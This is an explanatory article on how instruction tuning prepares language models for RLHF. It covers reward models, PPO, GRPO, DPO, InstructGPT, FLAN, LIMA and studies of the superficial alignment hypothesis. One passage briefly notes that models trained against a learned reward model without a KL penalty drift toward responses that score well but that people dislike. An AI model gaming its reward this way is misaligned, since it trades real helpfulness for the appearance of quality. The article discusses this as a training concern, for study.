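# Instruction-Tuned Models as the Starting Point for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

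## From pretrained model to preference-trained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which responses are better. People compare responses to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and most developers of leading chatbots have since adopted it or a similar method.

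Developers usually take a model that has only learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, across many kinds of task, before applying RLHF. This starting point matters because people and reward models can only score responses the model writes. If it never produces a good answer to some kind of request, RLHF can only favour its less bad answers.

### One prompt, two models

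A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. Its response to a question is therefore a guess at how a document containing that question would continue. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as a quiz sheet would, while an instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. The pretrained model may also have learned this fact, but it was not trained specifically to answer questions.

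Lambert also shows the contrast with two real models. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to continue. It correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same pretrained model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Tülu 3 had gone through preference training as well as instruction tuning, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole process rather than of instruction tuning alone.

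Examples like these understate what the pretrained model can do. When a prompt starts with a few questions and their answers, the model will often answer the next question, because an answer is the likely continuation. Researchers call this a few-shot prompt, and it is a fairer baseline than the question alone.

### Learning from demonstrations

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the data. Each example consists of a prompt $x$ and a good response $y$, which a person or another model has written. Let $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the $t$-th token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far. The loss over a dataset $D$ is

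$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Training lowers this number by making each token of the demonstrated response more probable. Pretraining sums the same term over every token of a document. In instruction tuning, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict what users type. They also wrap each message in markers showing whether the user or the assistant wrote it, and later training stages reuse that format.

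*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two weaknesses of imitation as reasons for going beyond it. The loss does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from an unimportant one, such as a different synonym. It also raises the probability of every demonstration in the dataset, including the poor ones.

### Learning from comparisons

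Comparisons provide information about quality that a single demonstration lacks. They are also easier to collect than scores out of ten. In early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so the researchers asked them to pick the best of several responses instead.

A reward model turns such choices into a number. Developers usually take a copy of the instruction-tuned model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single score, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. They then fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. On this model the probability that a person prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

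$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability or the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset had an average score of zero.

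### The reinforcement learning step

In the last stage, the language model generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each response as a whole. The algorithm then changes the language model's weights so that the tokens of high-scoring responses become more probable and those of low-scoring responses less so. The updated model generates the next batch of responses, so the training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own current output rather than from text written by others. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and it does so poorly on responses unlike those in its training data. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the starting model.

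The early language-model projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. PPO trains an additional network to predict a response's final score, reinforces tokens according to how far the result exceeds the prediction, and clips the updates to discourage large changes in one step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, omits this network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, so the rewards provide no training signal when they are all equal.

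Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but does not use reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on the comparisons, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

Verifiable rewards replace the reward model with an automatic check. A response earns 1 if its final answer matches the known answer to a math problem, or if its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers often report results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.05$, this chance is 5% for one attempt and about 96% for 64, so pass@1 and pass@64 can differ greatly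 for the same model.

### From one task to any instruction

The first RLHF experiments on large language models started without a general assistant. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For two tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful style and in a vividly descriptive style, they first fine-tuned the model on a collection of books. For summarisation, their main runs started from plain pretrained GPT-2, and they also tried starting from a supervised summariser.

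It is hard to tell from their results which starting model was better. Labellers preferred the summaries from the direct runs to those from the runs with a supervised start, by 80% to 20% on Reddit posts and 74% to 26% on news articles. But the directly trained model had mostly learned to copy. Sentences copied whole from the source made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news, against 6% and 30% for the run with a supervised start. The researchers suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The same labellers preferred the copied summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, which is not believable as a judgement of quality. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. In a small check, the researchers judged 26 of 30 accurate on Reddit posts, against 11 of 30 for the run with a supervised start.

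A year later, Stiennon and colleagues started every RLHF run from a model they had fine-tuned on one task, summarising Reddit posts. That supervised model wrote some of the first summaries for people to compare, and it supplied the initial weights for both the reward model and the model trained with RLHF. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. Some of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 percentage points.

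A starting model of this kind has to handle one task in one format, whereas an assistant has to work out the task from the request. When OpenAI's researchers sorted the prompts that users were sending to its models, 4.2% were for summarisation and 45.6% for open-ended writing. The rest included questions, brainstorming, chat and rewriting. Data for a single task could not prepare a model for that mixture, so the demonstrations had to become as varied as the requests.

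### The InstructGPT recipe

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made that change in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and set the pattern for later work. They started with GPT-3, then OpenAI's pretrained model, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. They named the finished models InstructGPT.

| Step | Training prompts | Written by labellers | Sent in by customers | What labellers supplied for each prompt |
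|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A demonstration response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | none | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers wrote most of the first set of prompts because customers seldom sent GPT-3 instruction-like prompts. OpenAI trained an early supervised model on labeller-written data, released it in beta in early 2021, and collected further prompts from its users. The later data collection therefore depended on an instruction-tuned model. Successors to that model wrote most of the responses that labellers ranked, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs for the reward model.

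Ouyang and colleagues used different supervised models as the baseline and as the starting point for PPO. The baseline went through the demonstrations 16 times, while the model used to start PPO went through them only twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in because this helped the later PPO training. They started the final reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public question-answering and language-understanding datasets, rather than from the instruction-tuned model, "mostly for historical reasons". Starting it from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model gave similar results.

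Labellers ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt next, the supervised model above that, and the models trained with PPO highest. GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of instruction tasks, did worse than the supervised model. At 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time, and to few-shot GPT-3's 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models similarly. The test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

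The 85% figure measures the combined effect of instruction tuning and RLHF, and the drop to 71% suggests that careful prompting could recover part of the advantage without training. The ranking shows that preference training improved on demonstrations alone. Every RLHF model in the comparison started from a supervised model, so the ranking can't show how well PPO would have worked from plain GPT-3.

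### Current practice and the term "base model"

Training recipes in 2026 generally still begin with supervised fine-tuning, but more stages now follow it. According to Lambert, a typical sequence has been instruction tuning, then preference training with RLHF or DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, from 2024, is a fully documented case that used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have moved reinforcement learning earlier and greatly expanded it. Some laboratories now train separate specialist models after a shared supervised stage and then distil them into one. Laboratories are far from agreeing on the best order for these stages.

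The literature uses "base model" in two senses. Often it means the pretrained model, before any instruction tuning, but it can also mean the model a given training run starts from, which may already be a finished assistant. Lambert uses the first sense for the model underlying InstructGPT, and the second when he describes the penalty that keeps a model close to the one "used at the start of training". This ambiguity can reverse the meaning of a claim, because saying that a model stays close to its base could mean either that it behaves like a text predictor or that it follows instructions. The terms "pretrained model" and "starting model" avoid the ambiguity.

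### Why results with verifiable rewards bear on RLHF only in part

Much recent evidence about starting models comes from mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically. Some of it should carry over to RLHF, because both methods sample responses from the model and reinforce the better ones. Lambert reports that many teams working with verifiable rewards keep only the problems that their starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If the model always or never solves a problem, its responses all get the same score and the algorithm has nothing to compare. This is less of a problem with a reward model, which gives graded scores and so can separate two mediocre answers that a checker would mark wrong.

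A learned reward model is easier to fool than an arithmetic checker. Because such a checker has few loopholes, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty and let the model drift further from its starting point, sometimes over hundreds or thousands of passes through the same problems. Doing this with a learned reward model encourages responses that score well but that people dislike. Human preferences also cover clarity, tone and helpfulness, for which no answer key exists. If a plain pretrained model learns mathematics well from a checker, that is therefore fairly weak evidence that it would make a good starting point for training on human preferences.

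## What training on many tasks gives a model

Instruction tuning began as a way to get pretrained models to do a new task from a description alone, without the worked examples of a few-shot prompt, rather than as preparation for RLHF. In 2021 two groups, one at Google and one in the open research collaboration BigScience, each fine-tuned a model on dozens of existing tasks phrased as instructions, then scored it against answer keys. They used no human preferences, reward model or reinforcement learning, so comparing the same model with and without instruction tuning helps isolate the effect of the supervised stage.

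### Building a multi-task instruction set

Researchers had already published hundreds of labelled datasets for tasks such as translation, question answering and sentiment classification. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2023) describes the raw material for instruction tuning as an input, an output and a template, which is text that expresses the task or connects the other two. The datasets supply the inputs and outputs but not the templates, which have to be written.

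Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An invented row of data might have the premise "A woman is walking two dogs in the park", the hypothesis "The woman is outdoors" and the label 0, where 0 means entailment, 1 means neutral and 2 means contradiction. If a pretrained model received only the two sentences, nothing would indicate that it should produce a zero. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) includes the template "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" and a matching output template that turns the three codes into "yes", "maybe" and "no". Filling in both templates gives the first pair below. The other pairs are further examples made from the same row.

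| Version | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | If "A woman is walking two dogs in the park" is true, is it also true that "The woman is outdoors"? | yes |
| With options | The same question, followed by a list: yes, maybe, no | yes |
| Few-shot | Several solved questions of this kind, then the same question | yes |
| Inverted | Write a sentence that must be true if "A woman is walking two dogs in the park" is true. | The woman is outdoors. |
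| Chain-of-thought | The same question, with a request to reason step by step | The woman is in a park, and parks are outdoors. The answer is yes. |

Each version becomes an ordinary instruction-tuning example. Without the list of options, a model may split its probability among several ways of saying yes, which can leave the correct answer ranked too low.

A model trained on one prompt template per task could learn to rely on a single wording. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets, up to three of which inverted the task, and picked one at random for every training example. Webson and colleagues instead put out an open call for templates, and 36 contributors produced a pool that grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. Training on more templates per dataset raised the model's median score on new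 tasks and made the score depend less on the wording of the prompt.

The datasets also differ greatly in size, so sampling in proportion to size would let a few of them dominate. Wei and colleagues capped the weight of each one. If dataset $i$ has $n_i$ examples and the cap is $K$, its share of the training mixture is

$$w_i = \frac{\min(n_i, K)}{\sum_j \min(n_j, K)}$$

Suppose three datasets have 2,000, 30,000 and 500,000 examples. If they were sampled in proportion to size, the largest would supply 94% of the mixture and the smallest 0.4%. With the cap of 3,000 that Wei and colleagues used, the shares become 37.5% for each of the two larger datasets and 25% for the smallest.

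Testing whether a model can handle new tasks requires keeping whole types of task out of training, not just individual questions, because a model trained on one inference dataset has already practised inference. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, and counted a dataset as unseen only if the training mixture contained nothing from its cluster. When they tested inference, they also removed paraphrase detection, which is closely related. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. Webson and colleagues trained one main model and held out four whole tasks: inference, sentence completion, identifying what a pronoun refers to, and identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses.

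### FLAN, T0 and Flan-PaLM

Wei and colleagues' model, FLAN, started from a pretrained Google model with 137 billion parameters. With zero-shot prompts and the best available template, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Most of its scores were also well above those of the pretrained model. But on seven commonsense and pronoun tasks, several of them phrased as sentences to finish, FLAN beat the pretrained model on only three. Pretraining already teaches a model to finish sentences, so instructions add little when a task is phrased that way.

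Model size also mattered. Instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because learning the 40 or so training tasks used up their capacity. This threshold did not hold generally. T0, with 11 billion parameters, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of its size, and later work found gains in even smaller models.

In 2022 Chung and colleagues at Google instruction-tuned PaLM, a model with up to 540 billion parameters, on 1,836 tasks and some chain-of-thought examples. The resulting model, Flan-PaLM, improved on PaLM by an average of 9.4% across tasks, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023).

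### The Flan Collection

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, examined which parts of the Flan-PaLM training method mattered. They instruction-tuned T5, a family of openly available Google models, mostly at the 3-billion-parameter size, and called the results Flan-T5. Their training set combined the FLAN and T0 data with a third collection, Super-Natural Instructions, and added dialogue, programming and reasoning examples, totaling about 15 million examples.

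They tested each model in three ways. The held-in tests used fresh questions from eight tasks in the training mixture. The chain-of-thought tests used five datasets, with prompts asking for a step-by-step explanation. The held-out tests were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (23 tasks on which PaLM had done worse than human raters).

Researchers trained five sizes of T5 on random subsets of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the full set of about 1,800. Every subset included the held-in test tasks. Scores on those tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, although larger models peaked later and declined less. Scores on MMLU rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the number of tasks added a similar amount, so going from 900 tasks to 1,800 would add about as much as going from 8 to 16. Every model except the smallest got its best MMLU score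 with the full set.

The two curves diverge, and the held-out curve matters more for a general assistant because users rarely ask for a task exactly as it appeared in training. Longpre and colleagues warn against extrapolating the trend beyond 1,800 tasks, because their count treats all tasks as equal and they saw signs that adding many tasks from one source stops helping.

They then removed one ingredient at a time from the recipe for the 3-billion-parameter model. These are the scores with zero-shot prompts:

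| Training mixture | Held-in tasks | Chain-of-thought tasks | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard, direct answer | BIG-Bench Hard, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 73.8 | 35.8 | 50.3 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 73.3 | 28.8 | 47.5 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Without inverted tasks | 73.8 | 32.2 | 41.7 | 18.4 | 15.7 |
| Without balanced weights | 71.2 | 32.3 | 45.4 | 15.1 | 13.8 |
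| Without few-shot examples | 72.5 | 38.9 | 47.3 | 27.6 | 18.6 |

Removing the chain-of-thought data hardly changed the held-in score, but it cut the chain-of-thought score by 7 points and nearly halved the step-by-step score on BIG-Bench Hard. With few-shot prompts, the step-by-step score fell from 35.2 to 12.0. Step-by-step reasoning on new tasks seems to need the whole training mixture, not just the chain-of-thought data, because removing any one of the four parts cost at least 15 points on that test.

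Another experiment gives cleaner evidence that the chain-of-thought data helps. Longpre and colleagues started with an equal mixture of six sources and left out one at a time. The chain-of-thought score fell from 41.4 to 29.1 without the chain-of-thought source, but stayed at 38.6 or higher when any other source was left out.

Making as little as 5% of the training examples few-shot raised zero-shot scores, and adding zero-shot examples raised few-shot scores. The researchers had expected a small model to gain one ability only at the expense of the other. The 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 also scored slightly higher on MMLU than OPT-IML-Max, an instruction-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of OPT-IML-Max's training tasks also appear in the Flan Collection, so the range of tasks is unlikely to explain the difference. They suspect that the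 variety of templates and prompt formats does, though the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

### Flan-T5 as a starting checkpoint

Longpre and colleagues also tested whether instruction tuning makes a model a better starting point for further training. They fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on one task at a time, for 100,000 steps each, and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. Flan-T5 did better overall, both on tasks it had already been trained on and on new ones. On five held-out tasks, which included inference from medical text and questions about biomedical research, it improved much faster than T5 and reached a higher peak. On some tasks with little data, Flan-T5 with no further training beat a T5 model fine-tuned on the task.

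Wei and colleagues had found a similar benefit with FLAN. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only a short sequence of numerical vectors placed before each input, a method called prompt tuning. With 32 training examples per task, this often worked more than 10% better on FLAN than on the pretrained model, even though FLAN had not been trained on tasks of the same type.

All of this further training was supervised, so a model could learn from the right answers in the training data even if it had been very unlikely to produce them. In RLHF, the model learns from responses it has sampled itself, so starting with a model that already produces reasonable answers might help even more. The Flan-T5 experiments make that plausible, but they don't test it.

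### When the tasks don't match the requests

MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard still closely resemble the datasets in the Flan Collection, but most requests that people send to an assistant do not. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. They used human labellers' preferences on prompts from OpenAI's customers to compare these two models with their own supervised baseline, a GPT-3 model they had trained on roughly 13,000 demonstrations.

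The FLAN and T0 models trailed the baseline by more than Ouyang and colleagues' description, "slightly worse", suggests. Labellers preferred the FLAN model's output to the baseline's 29.8 ± 2% of the time, and the T0 model's 26.8 ± 2% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. They preferred InstructGPT's output to the baseline's 73.4 ± 2% of the time. In direct comparisons, they chose InstructGPT over the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and over the T0 model 79 ± 4%. Training on the public datasets still helped somewhat, as the FLAN and T0 models scored above plain GPT-3 on a seven-point quality scale and about level with GPT-3 given a good few-shot prompt.

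Ouyang and colleagues' main explanation is that public datasets don't match how customers use the model. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Public datasets lean towards classification and question answering because the answers are easy to score automatically. Learning to reply "yes" to a question about two sentences gives a model little practice at writing a story. Ouyang and colleagues also doubt that public datasets can match the variety of real users' inputs.

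The test favoured the baseline because some of the baseline's training prompts, like the test prompts, came from users of OpenAI's models, although no customer contributed to both sets. Even so, training on 13,000 well-matched demonstrations gave much better results than training on a million poorly matched ones. The log-linear curve in the Flan Collection is therefore a much better guide to how well a model transfers to exam-like tasks than to how it will handle the prompts used in RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues suggest combining both types of data.

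### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Pretraining probably supplied much of GPT-3's ability to write stories, brainstorm and rewrite text, since 13,000 demonstrations seem too few to teach these skills from scratch. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning the training that follows, teaches the model which format to use with users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

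"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta on exactly 1,000 examples, with no preference training. The researchers took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, filtering for quality. They wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from Super-Natural Instructions. The prompts were diverse, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the model's responses with other models' on 300 prompts.

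Workers judged LIMA's responses equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time, and those of GPT-4 43% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. A smaller experiment tested dialogue. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations of several turns, yet it gave excellent replies in 45.2% of the turns in a set of test chats. After the researchers added 30 sample dialogues and retrained it, the figure rose to 76.1%, although so few dialogues can't have taught the model much about the world.

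Zhou and colleagues also found that more data didn't necessarily help. When they trained 7-billion-parameter models on up to sixteen times as much filtered Stack Exchange data, ChatGPT's ratings of the models' responses stayed flat. More diverse prompts and better responses in the training data did raise the ratings, so the plateau may reflect Stack Exchange more than instruction data in general. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) selected examples for how much information they added, and scores on a chat benchmark kept rising from 10,000 to 50,000 examples, even for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

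### Prompting without any tuning

If fine-tuning only brings out what a model already has, a good prompt might bring it out too. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first examined how far tuned models differ from pretrained ones. They had a tuned model write a response, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same prompt and response so far, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token.

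The chat version of Llama 2 7B had gone through both instruction tuning and RLHF. The token it produced was also the pretrained model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and among the pretrained model's top three at 92.2%. The two models tended to disagree on words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which set the tone of a reply or begin a refusal, and mostly agreed on words carrying facts. They disagreed most near the start of the response. Results were similar for two other pairs in which the tuned model had only supervised training.

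Lin and colleagues then tested URIAL, a method that puts a system prompt and three carefully styled examples before every request without changing the pretrained model's weights. On 1,000 test instructions, it matched or beat the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B and the RLHF-trained version of Llama 2 70B. Prompting did less well in Ouyang and colleagues' work with GPT-3, where the supervised model beat a well-chosen few-shot prompt. Some of the difference may be because Lin and colleagues used newer pretrained models and wrote examples that imitated the style of a polished chatbot.

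The token comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because at every position the pretrained model saw text that the tuned model had written, so it never had to reach a good answer on its own. In a 200-token response, a disagreement rate of about 8% means the pretrained model would probably have chosen a different token in about 16 places. One of these could be the opening word that decides whether it answers the question or adds another question to the list. A wrong digit in a calculation would also count as only one token. The comparison does support the claim that the facts in a tuned model's answers come mostly from pretraining.

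### Where more examples keep helping

The LIMA experiments relied on judgements of which response was better, and such judgements can favour a fluent answer that is wrong. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with known answers. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of one kind of task at a time: grade-school mathematics, questions that require combining several facts, coding, or following detailed instructions. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted to each case, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by roughly the same factor.

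GPT-4o sorted the errors that Llama 3 models made on the mathematics and multi-fact questions. Formatting errors largely disappeared after training on 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew to the full training set.

In another comparison, they trained Llama 3 8B on either the LIMA examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model got 14.7% of the test problems right, and the mathematics-trained model got 46.5%. But GPT-4o, given the same judging prompt that Zhou and colleagues used, preferred the LIMA-trained model's response 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's 0.24% of the time. This is a serious problem for the original evidence and a concern for preference training too, because such a judge would reward an answer's style over its correctness.

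Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification, but their results fit a narrower version of it fairly well. The model that reached 46.5% had also seen only 1,000 examples, and accuracy on single answers can't show whether the model gained a new ability or began to use an old one more reliably. One of their side results suggests the latter. A pretrained model got 8% of 100 questions about events after the pretraining cutoff right. After training on multi-fact reasoning, with no new facts in the data, it got 32% right. The gain must have come from better use of what the model already had, or from better guessing.

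*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated out the part of alignment it classed as superficial and added only that part to a pretrained model. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the model still fell short of the fully aligned one on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

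### How much information the training adds

Part of the disagreement comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which the hypothesis leaves undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a measurable quantity. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

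$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target score when it has access to the model. The program can contain a prompt, a small set of new weights or some compressed training examples, so evidence from prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on one scale. The hypothesis is then that access to a pretrained model reduces the program needed for many tasks from very long to short.

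No algorithm can compute the exact length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs and reported their lengths as upper bounds. They used open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks, but reaching a pretrained model's best performance usually took programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, models reached the same performance with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

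This explains much of the earlier disagreement. Pretraining makes good performance possible, and later training shortens the program needed to reach it. LIMA and URIAL show that a fair amount of that performance takes little data to reach, while Raghavendra and colleagues' curves show that the rest takes more. Post-training can include preference training and reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning, so the shorter programs can't be credited to instruction tuning alone. The measure also counts only the length of the final program, not the effort of finding it. A program of a few kilobytes could be enough to get good answers from a model that almost never produces one when sampled, and reinforcement learning depends on how often sampling produces them.

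### Changes inside the model

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews studies of how supervised fine-tuning affects a model's internal workings. Earlier researchers found that fine-tuned models attend more to instruction tokens, and that fine-tuning changes a model's confidence in its responses without changing where it stores facts. Others traced instruction following mainly to the final layers. Attempts to add new facts during fine-tuning tended to make models hallucinate more often. Ren and colleagues altered the knowledge involved in training and concluded that instruction tuning aligns instructions with knowledge the model already has, a finding that *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) also cites.

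In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared a small model's activations, the vectors of numbers passed between its layers, before and after fine-tuning. The activations themselves barely changed, with a cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point the same way) of at least 0.96. But Chopra also used a sparse autoencoder to break each activation down into a small number of more interpretable features. In a late layer, after training on an inference task, the similarity of those features fell to 0.557, and some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task.

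So a model can look almost unchanged by one measure and substantially changed by another, and neither measure is enough to tell whether the change is superficial. Chopra's results are also only indirect evidence about how a pretrained model becomes an assistant, because he started with a 1-billion-parameter model that was already instruction-tuned and trained it on one narrow task at a time. His autoencoder had learned its features from the original model, so part of the drop could be due to a poor fit to the new activations.

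### What the starting model gains

For preference training, the practical issue is what the model does differently when it samples a response. The evidence supports five gains, some more firmly than others:

- It recognises the task from the request. Wei and colleagues trained versions of FLAN on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, for instance pairing "The dog runs." directly with its French translation. In another version they put only the name of the task and dataset in front. Both did much worse on unseen tasks, so practice at the tasks themselves was not enough.
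- It answers in a suitable format. This is the cheapest gain. Zhou and colleagues found that as few as six examples could decide whether LIMA was able to produce text with a complex structure.
- It stops when the answer is finished. Lin and colleagues list repeating the question and making up further questions among the usual failures of untuned models. Zhou and colleagues ended every message in their training data with a special token that means only "end of turn", so that the model would learn to produce it. In RLHF the reward model scores the response as a whole, including anything the model adds after the answer.
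- It carries these habits over to tasks it hasn't seen. Zhou and colleagues checked 20 requests unlike anything in LIMA's training set, and judged 45% of the responses excellent and 20% failures, much the same as for familiar requests. Transfer is weaker when the training tasks are of a different kind from the requests, as the FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3 showed.
- It works through problems step by step, provided that the training set includes examples of this. Chain-of-thought data made up far fewer tasks than the other main sources in the Flan Collection, yet it had a large effect. Whether the reasoning in those examples has to be correct is a separate matter, as is whether reinforcement learning can later add abilities that the starting model lacks.

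## Why preference training works better from a competent model

RLHF relies throughout on responses sampled from the model, so a weak starting model causes trouble at each step. Instruction tuning changes which responses the model produces. Labellers compare these responses, and bad ones lead to uninformative comparisons. The reward model learns from the comparisons, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike the responses in them. Reinforcement learning can then only reinforce responses that the model produces during sampling.

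Even so, a supervised stage before preference training is useful rather than mathematically necessary, as the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes in an explainer on preference tuning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without one, starting from a pretrained model and training with verifiable rewards.

### Rare successes

GRPO shows the sampling problem most plainly. It turns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ of a group of $G$ responses into advantages, which set how strongly it makes each response more or less probable:

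$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If a checker awards 1 or 0 and only one response in a group of eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125. The correct response gets an advantage of about +2.6, and the other seven get about −0.4 each. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero.

If each of the eight responses in a group succeeds independently with probability $p$, all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$ and all eight succeed with probability $p^8$. GRPO gets a learning signal only from the remaining groups, which contain both successes and failures.

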